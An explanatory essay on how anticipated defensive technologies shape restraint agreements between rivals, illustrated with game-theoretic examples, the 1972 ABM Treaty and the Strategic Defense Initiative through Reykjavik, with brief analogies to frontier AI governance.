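# How Promised Defenses Affect Restraint Agreements Between Rivals, from Missile Defense to Frontier AI

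## How a promised defense can make an agreement harder or easier to reach

A restraint agreement is a deal in which rivals each limit the building, testing or use of a dangerous technology. The best-known examples are the treaties that capped American and Soviet nuclear missiles, and there are now proposals for similar limits on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A promised defense is a protective technology that someone has announced or expects but nobody has yet shown to work at the claimed scale. Missile shields are the standard example. In AI, the candidates include software that fixes security holes before attackers can use them, methods for making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend (alignment), and data centers hardened against attack.

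A government that expects a defense to protect it in ten years has less reason to accept limits today. Its rival, which would have to face that defense, has reason to be careful about what it signs. Yet the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms treaties while work on missile defenses continued, and some advocates of defense have argued that it would make disarmament possible. The effect of a promised defense depends on who believes in it, how strongly, and how the proposed agreement would affect the defense.

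### Deterrence by mutual vulnerability

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a response that would harm the attacker more than the attack could benefit it. Between nuclear powers, the threat depends on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a surprise attack and still devastate the attacker. When both sides have this capability, each can badly hurt the other even after being attacked first, a condition strategists call mutual vulnerability.

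The political scientist Robert Jervis gave an influential account of why mutual vulnerability to nuclear attack might be tolerable. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) took it as generally agreed that no defense against nuclear weapons was possible, but observed that the result resembled a world in which defense had the advantage. Neither side gained by striking first in a crisis. Security was also fairly cheap. Jervis put the cost of deterring a direct attack on the United States at under one percent of national product. Neither side had to match every new weapon the other built, because a small sum spent on protecting its own retaliatory forces could cancel a much larger sum spent on threatening them.

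A shield upsets this arrangement. If one side defends its cities, the other will want more missiles to be sure enough get through, so a cap on missiles is hard to keep without a cap on defenses. In the words of Time (1991), "only when defenses are constrained can offenses be reduced". Diplomats call this connection linkage.

Not everyone accepts that mutual vulnerability brings stability. The National Institute for Public Policy (2022), a US research institute, objected that this assumes every leader involved will put caution first, and complained that advocates of the doctrine have used it since the Cold War to argue against protecting American society. *Strategic Defense*, a mid-1980s paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, pointed to accidental launches and attacks by smaller countries. These are real gaps. For example, the threat of retaliation cannot stop a missile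 that no government meant to fire. The objections also matter for negotiations, because someone who finds mutual vulnerability intolerable will value escaping it very highly, and may reasonably want to pursue a defense even if it is unlikely to work.

### Why a shield can look like preparation for attack

Jervis's larger subject was the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbors, but it is harder for a state to protect itself without alarming other states. Britain needed a navy that could keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy strong enough for that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut their trade, whatever Britain intended.

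Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two conditions. The first is the offense-defense balance, meaning whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces. The second is whether observers can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. When defense is cheaper and easy to recognize, peaceful states can protect themselves without frightening each other, a situation Jervis called "doubly stable". If instead attack has the advantage and the weapons look alike, even peaceful states have reason to behave like aggressors. European leaders before 1914 believed they were close to this second situation.

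Nuclear weapons reverse the conclusion that a good defense would solve the problem. Jervis wrote, "In the context of deterrence, offensive weapons are those that provide defense." A state that could protect its own population could attack, or threaten to, without fearing retaliation. This is why some arms controllers of the period opposed interceptors around cities, which would make retaliation ineffective, but favored interceptors around missile silos, which would keep it possible.

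Defenses can help an attacker in non-nuclear conflicts too. Jervis wrote that "Criminals as well as policemen can use bulletproof vests", and noted that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defenses to cover the battlefield.

Charles Glaser, another political scientist, stated the thesis in the title of a 1984 article, "Why Even Good Defenses May Be Bad". He and Steve Fetter later applied it to an actual program in *National Missile Defense and the Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (2001). Around 2000 the United States was planning a limited national missile defense against "rogue states" such as North Korea, with no declared aim of stopping Russian or Chinese missiles. Glaser and Fetter argued that Russia and China would still see it as a threat. China then had only about 20 missiles able to reach the United States, each with a single warhead. Russia had far more,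 but even the limited system might weaken its deterrent in some scenarios, and Russia would expect the first deployment to lead to larger ones. The underlying worry is that a defense much too limited to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles a country had left after being attacked first.

This argument does not depend on the shield working, which makes it awkward for builders. Glaser and Fetter thought the planned system was unlikely to work, because a state able to build an intercontinental missile could also build decoys and other countermeasures. They still expected the political harm to relations with Russia and China to outweigh the system's benefits, unless Washington made ambitious efforts to reassure both. They considered surface-based systems that hit a missile while its engines are still burning the least troubling, since these might work against a small country's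 missiles and were the most likely to reassure Russia and China.

People who build defenses tend to underrate the problem because they know their own intentions. Jervis described how a government certain that its arms are purely protective assumes that its rival knows this too, and so reads any objection as proof of hostile plans. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told senators that countries complaining about the NATO treaty should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no one pursues them.

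*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. Both do best when defense has a strong advantage, because attack is difficult and a modest level of arms is enough to deter it. As the advantage moves toward offense, their welfare first falls and then rises again. If that is right, a technology that shifts the balance only part of the way from offense to defense could leave both sides worse off than before. A promised defense that only partly works might do this, although a two-state model is simpler than any real missile or software program.

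### Why inspection is hard to trade against secrecy

Even when both sides would prefer a deal, each needs a way to see that the other is keeping it. Fear of secret cheating is the usual explanation for why states so seldom limit their arms, but Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, found it incomplete. A state that wants to prove its good faith can open its bases and factories to inspectors, and fear of cheating doesn't explain why it so often refuses.

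They answer that inspectors looking for banned weapons also learn how to attack a base, how good the permitted forces are, and perhaps who in the government might be open to recruitment. A workable deal must therefore meet both a transparency requirement and a security requirement. Inspection must make cheating too likely to fail to be worth trying, but it must not give the inspecting side so much advantage that it would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the bargain.

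In Coe and Vaynman's formal model one state can arm in secret at a cost k. In any period the attempt succeeds with probability λ. The other state has a chance τ of detecting the attempt, and better inspection raises τ. Write S for the total value that a deal saves for the two sides, G for what the arming state gains if it succeeds, compared with its position under punishment, and δ for the weight it gives to the next period (slightly less than 1). A deal can keep that state honest only if

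δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the value of cheating minus its cost. The left-hand side is the largest reward the deal can offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that the other side discovers the cheating, either because the new weapon appears or because inspection catches the work in progress. The inequality sets a minimum for τ. The security requirement sets a maximum, since more openness also raises what the inspecting state could gain by attacking or out-arming the state it inspects. If the minimum is above the maximum, no deal exists. If openness revealed nothing except compliance, there would be no maximum and, surprisingly, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

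The historical evidence fits fairly well. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after 1991, even though it no longer had the weapons, because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow it. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, and the most successful limits covered battleships and other capital ships, which rivals could count through ordinary espionage. Most Cold War agreements also covered arms that each side could monitor on its own. These three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so a problem common to all of them is unlikely to be rare.

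Verifying an agreement requires more transparency when the technology is dual-use, meaning it can serve both attack and defense, or both civilian and military purposes, with little or no change. Coe and Vaynman contrast warships, which are large and distinctive, with cyber weapons. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre apply the trade-off between transparency and security to AI. They suggest that verification might rely on intrusive inspections, externally visible features of a weapon, or restrictions on computing hardware, but expect all three to be challenging.

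A half-built defense is probably at the difficult end of this scale. Much of the work happens in laboratories and in software, and a rival that inspected the defense closely enough to confirm its limits would also learn how to get past it. Sharing a defense raises the same problem, because a partner who knows how the system works also knows where it fails.

### Three ways a promise can block a deal

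In this invented example, Builder and Rival are two governments, and Builder is working on a defense. The numbers are unitless measures of how much each government values an outcome.

| Outcome | Defense fails | Defense works |
|---|---|---|
| Builder, with mutual restraint and the defense banned | 60 | 60 |
| Builder, with no agreement | 20 | 90 |
| Rival, with its offense capped and the defense left free | 60 | −200 |
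| Rival, with no agreement | 20 | 0 |

**Builder overvalues going without a deal.** If p is the probability that the defense works, refusing an agreement is worth 20 + 70p to Builder. This exceeds the 60 it would get from an agreement when p is above 40/70, or about 57 percent. If Builder's leaders think the chance is 70 percent, they expect 69 from refusing, so they refuse. But if the true chance is 10 percent, refusing is worth only 27, less than half the value of the agreement they rejected.

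This mistake is easy to make because success requires several things at once. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985), a study for the US Congress, split the feasibility of a missile shield into two questions: whether engineers could scale up the sensors, computers and lasers and combine them into a weapon system, and whether that system would still work against an opponent determined to defeat it. Progress on the components is little evidence that the system would withstand such an opponent. Uncertainty can also hinder agreement. Lamberth and Scharre note that states unsure of an emerging technology's military value may prefer to keep the option open, but they add that a weapon no military relies on yet may be easier to ban than one already in service.

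However, Builder is right to refuse on these numbers if the chance that the shield works really is above 57 percent. The threshold falls if Builder values racing with a working shield more highly. If Builder valued that outcome at 180, it would refuse at any chance above 25 percent, and critics of mutual vulnerability might well choose a similar figure. People who agree on the chance that the shield will work can therefore still disagree about whether to sign.

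**Rival fears having its missiles capped while the other side finishes its defense.** Under a deal that caps offensive weapons but not the defense, Rival gets 60 from mutual restraint if the defense fails. If the defense works, Rival gets −200, because it has given up the missiles it would have needed to get through. Without a deal, Rival is free to build up, and gets 20 if the defense fails and 0 if it works. If the defense works with probability q, Rival's expected payoff is 60 − 260q from signing and 20 − 20q from refusing, so it signs only if q is at most 40/240, about 17 percent.

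Rival can therefore be right to refuse an agreement even if it thinks the shield has only a 20 percent chance of working. At q = 20 percent, signing is worth 8 to Rival and refusing is worth 16. A defense that most experts dismiss can block an agreement in this way, and telling Rival that the shield will probably never work does not answer its concern. Rival would need to be nearly certain that the shield will fail, or the defense itself would have to be limited.

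Builder thinks the defense has a 60 percent chance of working and will not accept a ban on it. Rival puts the chance at 20 percent and will not accept a deal without a ban. They therefore cannot agree, even though both would gain from a ban if the true chance is 10 percent. In practice, negotiators look for a compromise, such as limits on testing or a delay in deployment, but this can also fail, as it did at the 1986 Reykjavik summit. If both governments put the chance at 30 percent, for example, both would accept a ban, but they still could not agree to cap offense alone.

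**Domestic opponents gain an argument against signing.** In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, so a minority can block it whatever the president and most of the Senate believe about the defense. A promised shield lets that minority propose an alternative to the treaty other than an endless arms race. President Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a research program on shields against nuclear missiles, affected the debate this way in the mid-1980s. The Heritage Foundation asked whether any Soviet cuts could do enough for US security to justify giving up or even delaying the program. The argument also applies beyond missile defense. Wolfsthal (2020) describes critics who regard nuclear agreements as an unnecessary constraint on American freedom of action, and such a constraint looks even less necessary when a technical alternative seems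 near.

Coe and Vaynman are skeptical of explanations that rest on domestic politics. They think hawks can block arms control only because the trade-off between transparency and security keeps inspections too weak to satisfy them. That may be true of ordinary weapons, but it is less convincing for a promised defense, because even a perfectly verified ban would prohibit what its opponents want to build.

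A treaty's supporters can have different reasons for backing it. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), people have sought disarmament, stability and advantage over the other side from negotiations, and successful agreements have served several of these purposes at once. Supporters who want advantage seem the most likely to leave when someone promises them a bigger advantage outside the treaty.

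### Two ways a promise can help

**Insurance against cheating.** In the table, mutual restraint is worth a reliable 60. Now suppose there is a 30 percent chance of undetected cheating, which would leave the honest side with a loss of 100. Restraint is then worth 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 100 = 12. That is less than the 20 from a race in which the defense fails, so a cautious government races. If both sides share a defense that cuts the loss from 100 to 10, restraint is worth 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 10 = 39, and the government prefers the deal. Restraint is worth more than 20 as long as the chance of cheating is below 25 percent without the shared defense, or below about 57 percent with it.

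This is an old idea in the theory of cooperation. Jervis argued that states that can withstand being cheated find it easier to trust others, because they have time to wait and see. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, some American analysts thought that the United States and the Soviet Union would both benefit if the Soviets hardened their missiles against attack. According to The American Spectator's *The Reagan Doctrine*, Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko made a related proposal in 1962, suggesting that the two powers disarm quickly and that each keep defenses against nuclear weapons as "a cover" in case the other cheated. The conservative magazine adds that the Soviet Union was well behind at the time and had more to gain from disarmament, so the offer is weak evidence that Moscow valued defenses as insurance against cheating.

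Research without deployment can provide weaker insurance against a rival breaking an agreement. The Office of Technology Assessment listed, among the aims ascribed to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the ability to deploy defenses promptly if the Soviet Union suddenly abandoned its treaty commitments. A government with that ability can sign a ban with less anxiety, but its rival may see the research as preparation to abandon the ban first.

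A defense that protects a state against cheating can also threaten its rivals. Jervis warned that a state might use its protection as cover for hostile acts, and that a state that feels secure because it is stronger than its neighbors will frighten them into arming. He thought the best position was one in which being cheated would do little damage but a breakdown of cooperation would still be costly in the long run. If only one side has a defense and it works well, a breakdown is no longer costly for that side. Even when everyone has the defense, some of the protection can be lost to risk compensation, the tendency to take more risk because a safety measure makes an activity seem safer.

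**Bargaining leverage.** A promised defense can also give Builder leverage before it is built, because Rival will give up more for an agreement if it thinks the defense might work. If Rival is certain that the defense will fail, having no deal is worth 20 to it, so it would give up as much as 40 of the 60 that restraint offers to get an agreement. If it gives the defense an even chance of working, having no deal is worth only 10, so it would give up as much as 50.

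Reagan's supporters claimed that the missile-defense program had brought the Soviet Union back to arms talks it had walked out of. The Office of Technology Assessment recorded this claim as one position in a contested debate and did not endorse it. The timing is suggestive at most, since governments return to negotiations for many reasons. A concession that the other side explicitly tied to limits on the defense would be better evidence of leverage. The Heritage Foundation described such an offer, in which Moscow proposed reductions in offensive weapons in return for a ban on strategic defenses.

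Its advice on how to respond shows the difficulty. It argued that Washington should treat such proposals as steps toward a transition to defenses. Washington would then have accepted the Soviet cuts but kept the shield that Moscow wanted it to trade for them. A planned defense gives its builder leverage only if the builder is willing to trade it away, and in the example Builder will not do so once it puts the chance of success above 57 percent. Rival's belief can also make a deal easier or harder to reach. If Rival thinks the defense has an even chance of succeeding, it will make large concessions for a deal that limits the defense but refuse any deal that does not.

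### What to ask of each case

All five effects can appear in the same negotiation, and governments seldom say which one moved them. The example suggests what evidence would help to tell them apart:

- Who believed in the defense, and how strongly? Builder's belief matters at about 57 percent and Rival's at about 17, so general talk of optimism or skepticism is not enough.
- Would the agreement have limited the defense? A ban tests whether Builder will give the defense up. A deal that leaves it free tests whether Rival can bear the risk.
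- Did the defense threaten the rival? Interceptors around missile silos and interceptors around cities may use similar technology and have opposite effects on retaliation.
- Could the two sides have shared it? Insurance depends on this, and so does the question of what each would have had to reveal to the other.
- What happened, both to the agreement and to the defense? A refusal that looked prudent when the shield was ten years away looks different if it was still ten years away two decades later.

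## The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty: limiting defense in order to limit offense

On May 26, 1972, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) in Moscow. An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system tracks incoming missiles by radar and fires interceptor missiles at them. Both countries were building one, and the treaty limited each to defending its capital and one field of missile silos. The two leaders also signed a five-year freeze on offensive missile launchers that day. The two agreements are known as SALT I, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks that produced them.

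### Galosh, Glassboro and Sentinel

The Soviet Union began deploying missile defenses first. *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966), a Defense Department draft memorandum for President Lyndon Johnson, reported that the Soviets were deploying one system around Moscow and might be deploying a second type elsewhere in the country. NATO called the Moscow interceptor Galosh. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to respond with an American system, Nike-X, starting with 25 cities at a cost of about $10 billion over ten years. They told Johnson that the system might save 30 to 50 million lives in a nuclear war.

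Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara disagreed. He expected the Soviet Union to respond to a heavy American shield by adding enough missiles to cancel it. Johnson held off on full deployment and sought talks, and in June 1967 he met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey. Read's *Discussion of ABMs and Strategic Arms Limitations at Glassboro*, the official American record, reports that McNamara used lunch on the first day to urge limits on both offensive and defensive weapons. Kosygin replied that offensive weapons were the real trouble and that he would agree only if talks covered both kinds. Johnson said he was proposing this. Kosygin was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones, and he doubted that arms talks could achieve much during the Vietnam War.

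Kosygin had argued for missile defenses more fully in London that February. According to notes in the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967), he accused the Americans of a philosophy of "killing people in the cheapest possible way", and said that if every country could perfect its defenses, mankind could live in peace. But he also granted that one side's defenses stimulate the other side's offense, that ABM systems were very costly, and that any child knew offensive weapons were easier to buy. So the Soviet and American governments agreed on much of the economics five years before the treaty.

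Three months after Glassboro, McNamara announced that the United States would build a missile defense after all. The system, Sentinel, was to be a "thin" defense against the small missile force China was expected to develop, and would cost about $5 billion. The University of Toronto's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* recounts that most of his argument was against a heavy shield. He warned in the same speech that pressure would build to expand the thin one.

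The editorial *The Wrong Race* (1967) discussed McNamara's warning about a "mad momentum" in new nuclear weapons. In *The Decision to Deploy the ABM*, Halperin (1972) considered the San Francisco speech the most puzzling event in the affair and looked for an explanation in bureaucratic and domestic politics. Some observers saw a diplomatic use for Sentinel. In Time's *The Missing Card*, an expert at RAND, a research institute, said no perfect defense was possible but Washington had needed a card to play.

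Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard in 1969. He planned 12 sites, the first of which would protect silos for Minuteman, the main US land-based missile. Burr (2001) recounts in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* that the Senate split evenly on funding that August, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie.

### The arithmetic of missile defense

If an interceptor has an 80 percent chance of destroying a warhead and the defender fires two at each warhead, the chance that both miss is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, assuming the shots are independent. Out of 1,000 warheads, 40 would get through. McNamara (1967) estimated in *Mutual Deterrence* that 400 one-megaton weapons would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry, so 40 would still be a catastrophe.

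Assuming that interceptors fail independently favors the defense, because one radar guides many of them. If the radar has a 10 percent chance of failing and letting all 1,000 warheads through, the average number that get through rises from 40 to 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 40 = 136. Radars were large, few and hard to protect. The Grand Forks site in North Dakota relied on two. Nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, including those of the defender's own interceptors, could blind them.

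The defender also has to pay for two interceptors for every warhead the attacker adds. If an interceptor costs more than half as much as a warhead, the attacker can cancel each improvement for less than the defender spent on it. Decoys make the comparison much worse for the defender. If each warhead travels with nine decoys that radar cannot tell from the warhead, 1,000 warheads become 10,000 targets. A defender with 2,000 interceptors can shoot once at a fifth of them, which stops about 160 warheads and lets about 840 through.

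Pentagon researchers had reached this conclusion years earlier. DDR&E's *BMD Assessment* (1961) called the prospect of defending cities against a mass Soviet attack "bleak". The researchers were confident that interceptors could hit missiles arriving at a slow rate, but thought the attacker could always add decoys and warheads more cheaply than the defender could add firepower.

Defending silos is easier than defending cities, since the defender needs only some of its missiles to survive. The physicist Hans Bethe, a critic of city defense, accepted short-range Sprint interceptors for protecting silos, according to Time's *The ABM*. But four Safeguard sites would save only about 10 Minuteman missiles in the worst case projected for 1979, according to a January 1971 White House staff estimate quoted by Burr.

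### Multiple warheads

The cheapest way to counter a missile defense was to put several warheads on each missile. Multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs, let one missile send warheads to different targets. The National Security Archive's *Multiple Independently Targetable Reentry Vehicles (MIRVs)* describes the 1966 U.S. decision to enlarge Minuteman's third stage, which made room for MIRVs.

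John Foster, the Pentagon's research chief, told Congress in 1969 that the United States had to hedge against the Soviet Union extending Galosh to more cities and converting its Tallinn system from air defense to missile defense. Krepon's *Why MIRV?* pairs this testimony with an exchange from 1974, after the treaty had removed most of the danger. Asked why the country needed MIRVs if the Soviet Union had no ABM deployment, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger answered, "We do not."

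The United States kept them anyway. Defenses had encouraged the program but were not the only reason for it. Arms Control Wonk (2016) quotes Nixon's first defense secretary, Melvin Laird, who later said that the weapons were also a cheap way to modernize and left more warheads after a Soviet first strike.

The Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in 1975, when the United States had no extensive missile defense to overcome. The classified US history *MIRV* (1976) opens with this puzzle. According to *In defense of silo-based ICBMs* (2021), missile defense played no real part in the Soviet decision. MIRVs also lasted much longer than Safeguard, which Congress soon shut down. The United States did not withdraw its last ten-warhead Peacekeeper missile until 2005, according to *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV* in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

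### How the talks reached two sites each

Formal talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969. In April 1970 the United States offered to let each side defend only its capital. Burr suggests that Nixon and Kissinger, his national security adviser, may have expected a refusal, which would have helped them ask Congress for more Safeguard sites. But the Soviet delegation liked the offer. The United States then proposed four American sites around silos against one Soviet site around Moscow, which the Soviets thought absurd. Kissinger privately admitted that he had "no military rationale" for the silo sites.

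Moscow wanted a treaty on defenses alone, which would have left it free to continue its missile buildup, although in 1967 Kosygin had insisted on covering both offense and defense. Nixon and Kissinger insisted on limiting both together. Garrity and Mahan's *Nixon and Arms Control* traces how Kissinger secured this link through secret meetings with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. The two governments announced the framework on May 20, 1971. The number of missile defense sites each side could have remained open until April 1972, when an American negotiator and two Soviet counterparts worked out a compromise on a flight back from a skiing trip in Lapland.

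### What the treaty allowed

Article I prohibited a defense of the whole country, or a base for one. Article III permitted two exceptions for each side:

- One site centered on the national capital, with at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptors.
- One site containing silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), with the same limits.

The sites each had a radius of 150 kilometers, and their centers had to be at least 1,300 kilometers apart. The treaty also restricted radars, which take years to build and could have provided the base for a wider defense. A protocol of July 3, 1974, limited each country to one site and 100 interceptors. The Soviet Union kept its site at Moscow and the United States kept its site at Grand Forks, and each could switch once to the other type of location.

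Article V banned developing and testing, as well as deploying, ABM systems or components that were "sea-based, air-based, space-based, or mobile land-based". Both sides could still develop and test fixed land-based systems at agreed ranges.

Negotiators addressed unfamiliar technologies such as lasers in Agreed Statement D, one of the *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements Regarding the Treaty* (1972). If either side created ABM systems "based on other physical principles" that could substitute for interceptors, launchers or radars, specific limits on them would be subject to discussion and agreement. The State Department (1972) told Nixon that the treaty would not permit deployment of such systems. In 1985 the Reagan administration disputed how far the treaty restricted developing and testing them.

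Each side would use its own satellites and other "national technical means" to check compliance, and promised not to interfere with the other's. These methods could detect large radars and launch sites, so neither government had to accept the intrusive inspections that Coe and Vaynman identify as an obstacle to arms control.

The treaty had no end date, but Article XV let either party leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" related to its subject had jeopardized its "supreme interests". The United States used this clause to withdraw in 2002.

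### The freeze on offensive missiles

The companion agreement limited launchers for five years. Neither side could start building new fixed ICBM launchers, and each could add submarine launchers only as replacements for older ones (*Interim Agreement*, 2021).

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers, existing or under construction | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine missile launchers before replacements | 656 | 740 |
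| Maximum submarine missile launchers | 710 | 950 |
| Maximum modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

The agreement did not limit warheads, so the United States could continue fitting MIRVs to its missiles. It could enter into force only together with the ABM Treaty. On May 9, 1972, the chief US negotiator, Gerard Smith, also tied the treaty to future offensive limits, declaring that failure to reach a fuller offensive agreement within five years could justify leaving the treaty. The two sides reached no such agreement in that time, but the United States stayed in the treaty.

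### Why both governments agreed

The usual explanation, which has good evidence behind it, is that both sides had stopped believing in a nationwide defense and so had little to lose. In August 1970 the CIA reported that Moscow had scaled back its defenses, probably because it recognized that a determined attack could saturate or exhaust them. But earlier doubts had not stopped Galosh or Sentinel. Pentagon researchers had been pessimistic since 1961, and Kosygin had conceded the cost problem in 1967.

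The pessimism was not complete, either. In 1969 Kissinger advised Nixon that an ABM ban was "probably not in our interest", because a ban would improve the Soviet ability to retaliate. The American *Special SALT Brief Notes* (1972) described limits on Soviet defenses as critically important to getting US missiles through. Officials could doubt their own defense and still worry about the other side's. In the Builder and Rival example, that combination favors a ban, because each government gives up a defense it has limited confidence in and removes a risk it does not want to run.

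Opposition in Congress helps to explain why Washington settled for so little. According to the same briefing notes, full Safeguard could not pass "under any circumstances". However, this explanation partly overlaps with the one based on pessimism, because technical doubts were among the reasons for the opposition. It also does not explain why the Soviets agreed, since they would have had less reason to make concessions in return for limits on Safeguard if they had been certain that Congress would block it.

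Soviet concern about American technology fills some of that gap. Safeguard was much more ambitious than the Moscow system, at least on paper, and Kissinger noted in January 1970 that Soviet negotiators were worried about it. Moscow preferred a treaty on defenses alone but accepted an offensive freeze to get one, which is fairly direct evidence of American bargaining leverage. The freeze was a modest concession, since the Soviet Union kept more launchers than the United States and could finish those under construction. Kissinger also thought that the American opening to China and Soviet interest in a Berlin settlement gave him leverage.

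Cost is harder to separate from pessimism about whether missile defense would work, because the expense of matching cheap warheads with interceptors was a large part of the technical case against it. Cost mattered to both governments, but alone it would have been a reason for each to cancel its own program. A treaty also limited the other side's defense, which each would otherwise have had to overcome.

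The negotiations over future technologies are the best evidence for the pessimism explanation. In 1971 Nixon told his delegation to seek a ban on space-based and other mobile systems, but to allow research and development on fixed land-based lasers, which interested his administration. The Soviet negotiator Aleksander Shchukin asked why the treaty should prohibit new components that might do the same job better and more cheaply. Both governments were more willing to give up existing kinds of defense than to rule out better ones. Kissinger had wanted to postpone the question because future systems would not be an "operational problem" until the 1980s.

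## The Strategic Defense Initiative and the Reykjavik summit, 1983 to 1986

On March 23, 1983, President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research program, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), was still years from a working weapon in October 1986, when Reagan met the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in Reykjavik, Iceland. The two leaders came close to agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons within ten years, but they left without a deal after failing to settle whether the United States could test parts of its planned defense outside a laboratory.

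### What the program proposed to build

Reagan's speech, *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* (Reagan 1983), included several caveats. He warned that scientists might not finish the work before the end of the century. He promised to stay within the 1972 ABM Treaty and said that a defense could lead to arms control measures eliminating the missiles. He also admitted that a country with both a shield and offensive missiles could look aggressive, which is close to the objection Glaser published the following year. But he called reliance on retaliation "a sad commentary on the human condition", and the ABM Treaty had kept both countries reliant on it.

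That summer a government study team drew up a five-year, $25 billion research plan. Gerold Yonas recalls in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* that the plan was meant to support a later decision about deployment. Yonas led the team's panel on directed-energy weapons and went on to become SDI's first chief scientist. The candidate weapons for destroying missiles included chemical lasers in orbit, particle beams, and large lasers on the ground. The physicist Edward Teller promoted an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion.

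The defense would attack missiles at several stages of flight. The most valuable stage is the boost phase, while the engines are burning, because the missile is easy to see and still carries all its warheads and decoys. Later layers would have to distinguish warheads from decoys in space, or stop the warheads as they fell toward their targets. Soviet advisers told Gorbachev that the Americans expected such a system to let through at most 0.1 percent of attacking missiles, according to documents that Yonas quotes. Three layers could achieve this if each stopped 90 percent of what reached it and their failures were independent, since 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. If the boost-phase layer stopped only half of the missiles, leakage would rise to 0.5 percent even if the other layers still stopped 90 percent. The other layers would probably stop less than that, because the second layer would face five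 times as many warheads and decoys.

Yonas writes that by 1986 the program had few if any technical accomplishments that could have set off a large arms race. In 1985 he told Secretary of State George Shultz that the research would take a long time and might not succeed, which left Shultz unsatisfied. Reagan's science adviser, Jay Keyworth, later called the X-ray laser "a pack of lies". Reagan himself claimed that scientists were convinced a defense was practical and could be ready to deploy "within a very few years".

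### Nitze's criteria and the broad interpretation

Paul Nitze, who advised Reagan and Shultz on arms control, wanted to connect the program to a negotiated reduction in missiles. In a speech in Philadelphia on February 20, 1985, described in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, he called for a radical reduction in offensive nuclear arms over ten years. Nitze held that the United States should deploy defenses only if they were effective, could survive an attack, and were cheaper to expand than to overcome. He called this last condition "cost-effectiveness at the margin", according to *No Retirement, 1989–2004*, a chapter of the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*.

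McNamara had used the same cost argument against heavy city defenses in the 1960s. The survivability condition was especially hard for weapons in orbit to meet, because an enemy able to destroy them would have reason to do so at the start of a war or before it.

Some Pentagon officials, including Assistant Secretary of Defense Richard Perle, suspected that Nitze was looking for a way to trade SDI for an arms agreement. *The Strategic Concept*, another chapter of the biography, says that Nitze did want a deal, but saw it as part of a transition from offensive weapons to defenses.

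The ABM Treaty was a more immediate obstacle, because it banned the development and testing of space-based systems. In 1985 Pentagon and State Department lawyers concluded that this ban did not cover defenses based on new physical concepts, a reading that became known as the broad interpretation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact* (1986), the lawyers argued that the treaty defined ABM systems in terms of 1972 technology and that Soviet negotiators had refused an American proposal to ban exotic weapons.

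Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, disclosed the broad interpretation of the ABM Treaty on television on October 6, 1985. Gerard Smith, who had negotiated the treaty for the United States, complained that it would gut the agreement, and many NATO allies opposed it. Later that month Shultz announced that Washington would keep to the narrow interpretation, although it considered the broad one fully justified. He added that the narrow interpretation allowed all the testing the United States was planning. Washington had therefore promised restraint while claiming the legal right to abandon it. A year later, a promise to do only what the treaty permitted could mean accepting either the narrow limits or the much looser broad ones.

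### The offer to share the defense

Gorbachev went to Reykjavik with large concessions because he urgently wanted to avoid an arms race. Blanton and Savranskaya, in *Reykjavik*, quote him telling aides that without compromise the Soviet Union would be "pulled into an arms race beyond our power". He offered to halve strategic weapons, including the heavy Soviet missiles that most worried Washington. In return, he wanted both sides to stay in the ABM Treaty and confine missile-defense research to laboratories for ten years.

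On the afternoon of October 11, Reagan offered to sign a treaty committing the United States to share the benefits of strategic defense as the two countries eliminated their ballistic missiles. The American *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for that session records him arguing that defenses would protect both countries against cheating and against missiles from elsewhere. The next morning he compared defenses to the gas masks people kept after governments outlawed poison gas. This is the insurance argument for a promised defense. In theory, sharing the shield would also have removed the threat to the Soviet deterrent.

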